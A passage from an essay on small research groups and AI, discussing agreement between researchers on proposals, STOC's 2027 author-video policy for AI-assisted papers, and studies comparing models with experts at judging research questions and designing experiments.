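Talking did not bring the two pairs closer together overall. Agreement rose only when researchers were strongly confident, and that result rests on just 76 comparisons before the discussions and 65 after. One cause of disagreement was a misread proposal, which is the sort of mistake a receiver is meant to catch. But each pair had only an hour for 15 proposals, or four minutes each, whereas MIRI suggests 45 minutes on one question. The researchers could also agree and still be wrong.

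### Understanding when AI systems prove theorems

AI systems now prove major theorems, so a group that wants a new result may do better to ask a model than to meet for six months. MIRI, however, mainly wanted its readers to understand more themselves. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have had to consider how much such understanding matters. They explain in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC lists 1,665. Every paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and why the results are interesting. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers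 may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Members of a MIRIx group would have had practice at this, because a good receiver asks for the same explanations. Understanding can also lead to the next question. Garrabrant noticed the problem that led to logical induction while writing up the Benford algorithm, and someone who had received the algorithm from a model might have missed it.

A group also has to decide which questions are worth answering, and it isn't clear how far models can help with that. Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly better. The best model chose the better proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers, and the other models did no better than chance. The best model's score fell to 48% when it was set to reason less. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers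 had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't, and one of its authors agreed that the fair comparison was with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Models do much better when someone gives them a problem with a measurable result. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested them on designing experiments and found that the best model needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. Neither test covers theory, where nobody can measure whether a definition will matter for future AI systems. A small group that wants to use models could let them attempt the proofs and spend its meetings choosing the questions and working out what the answers mean.
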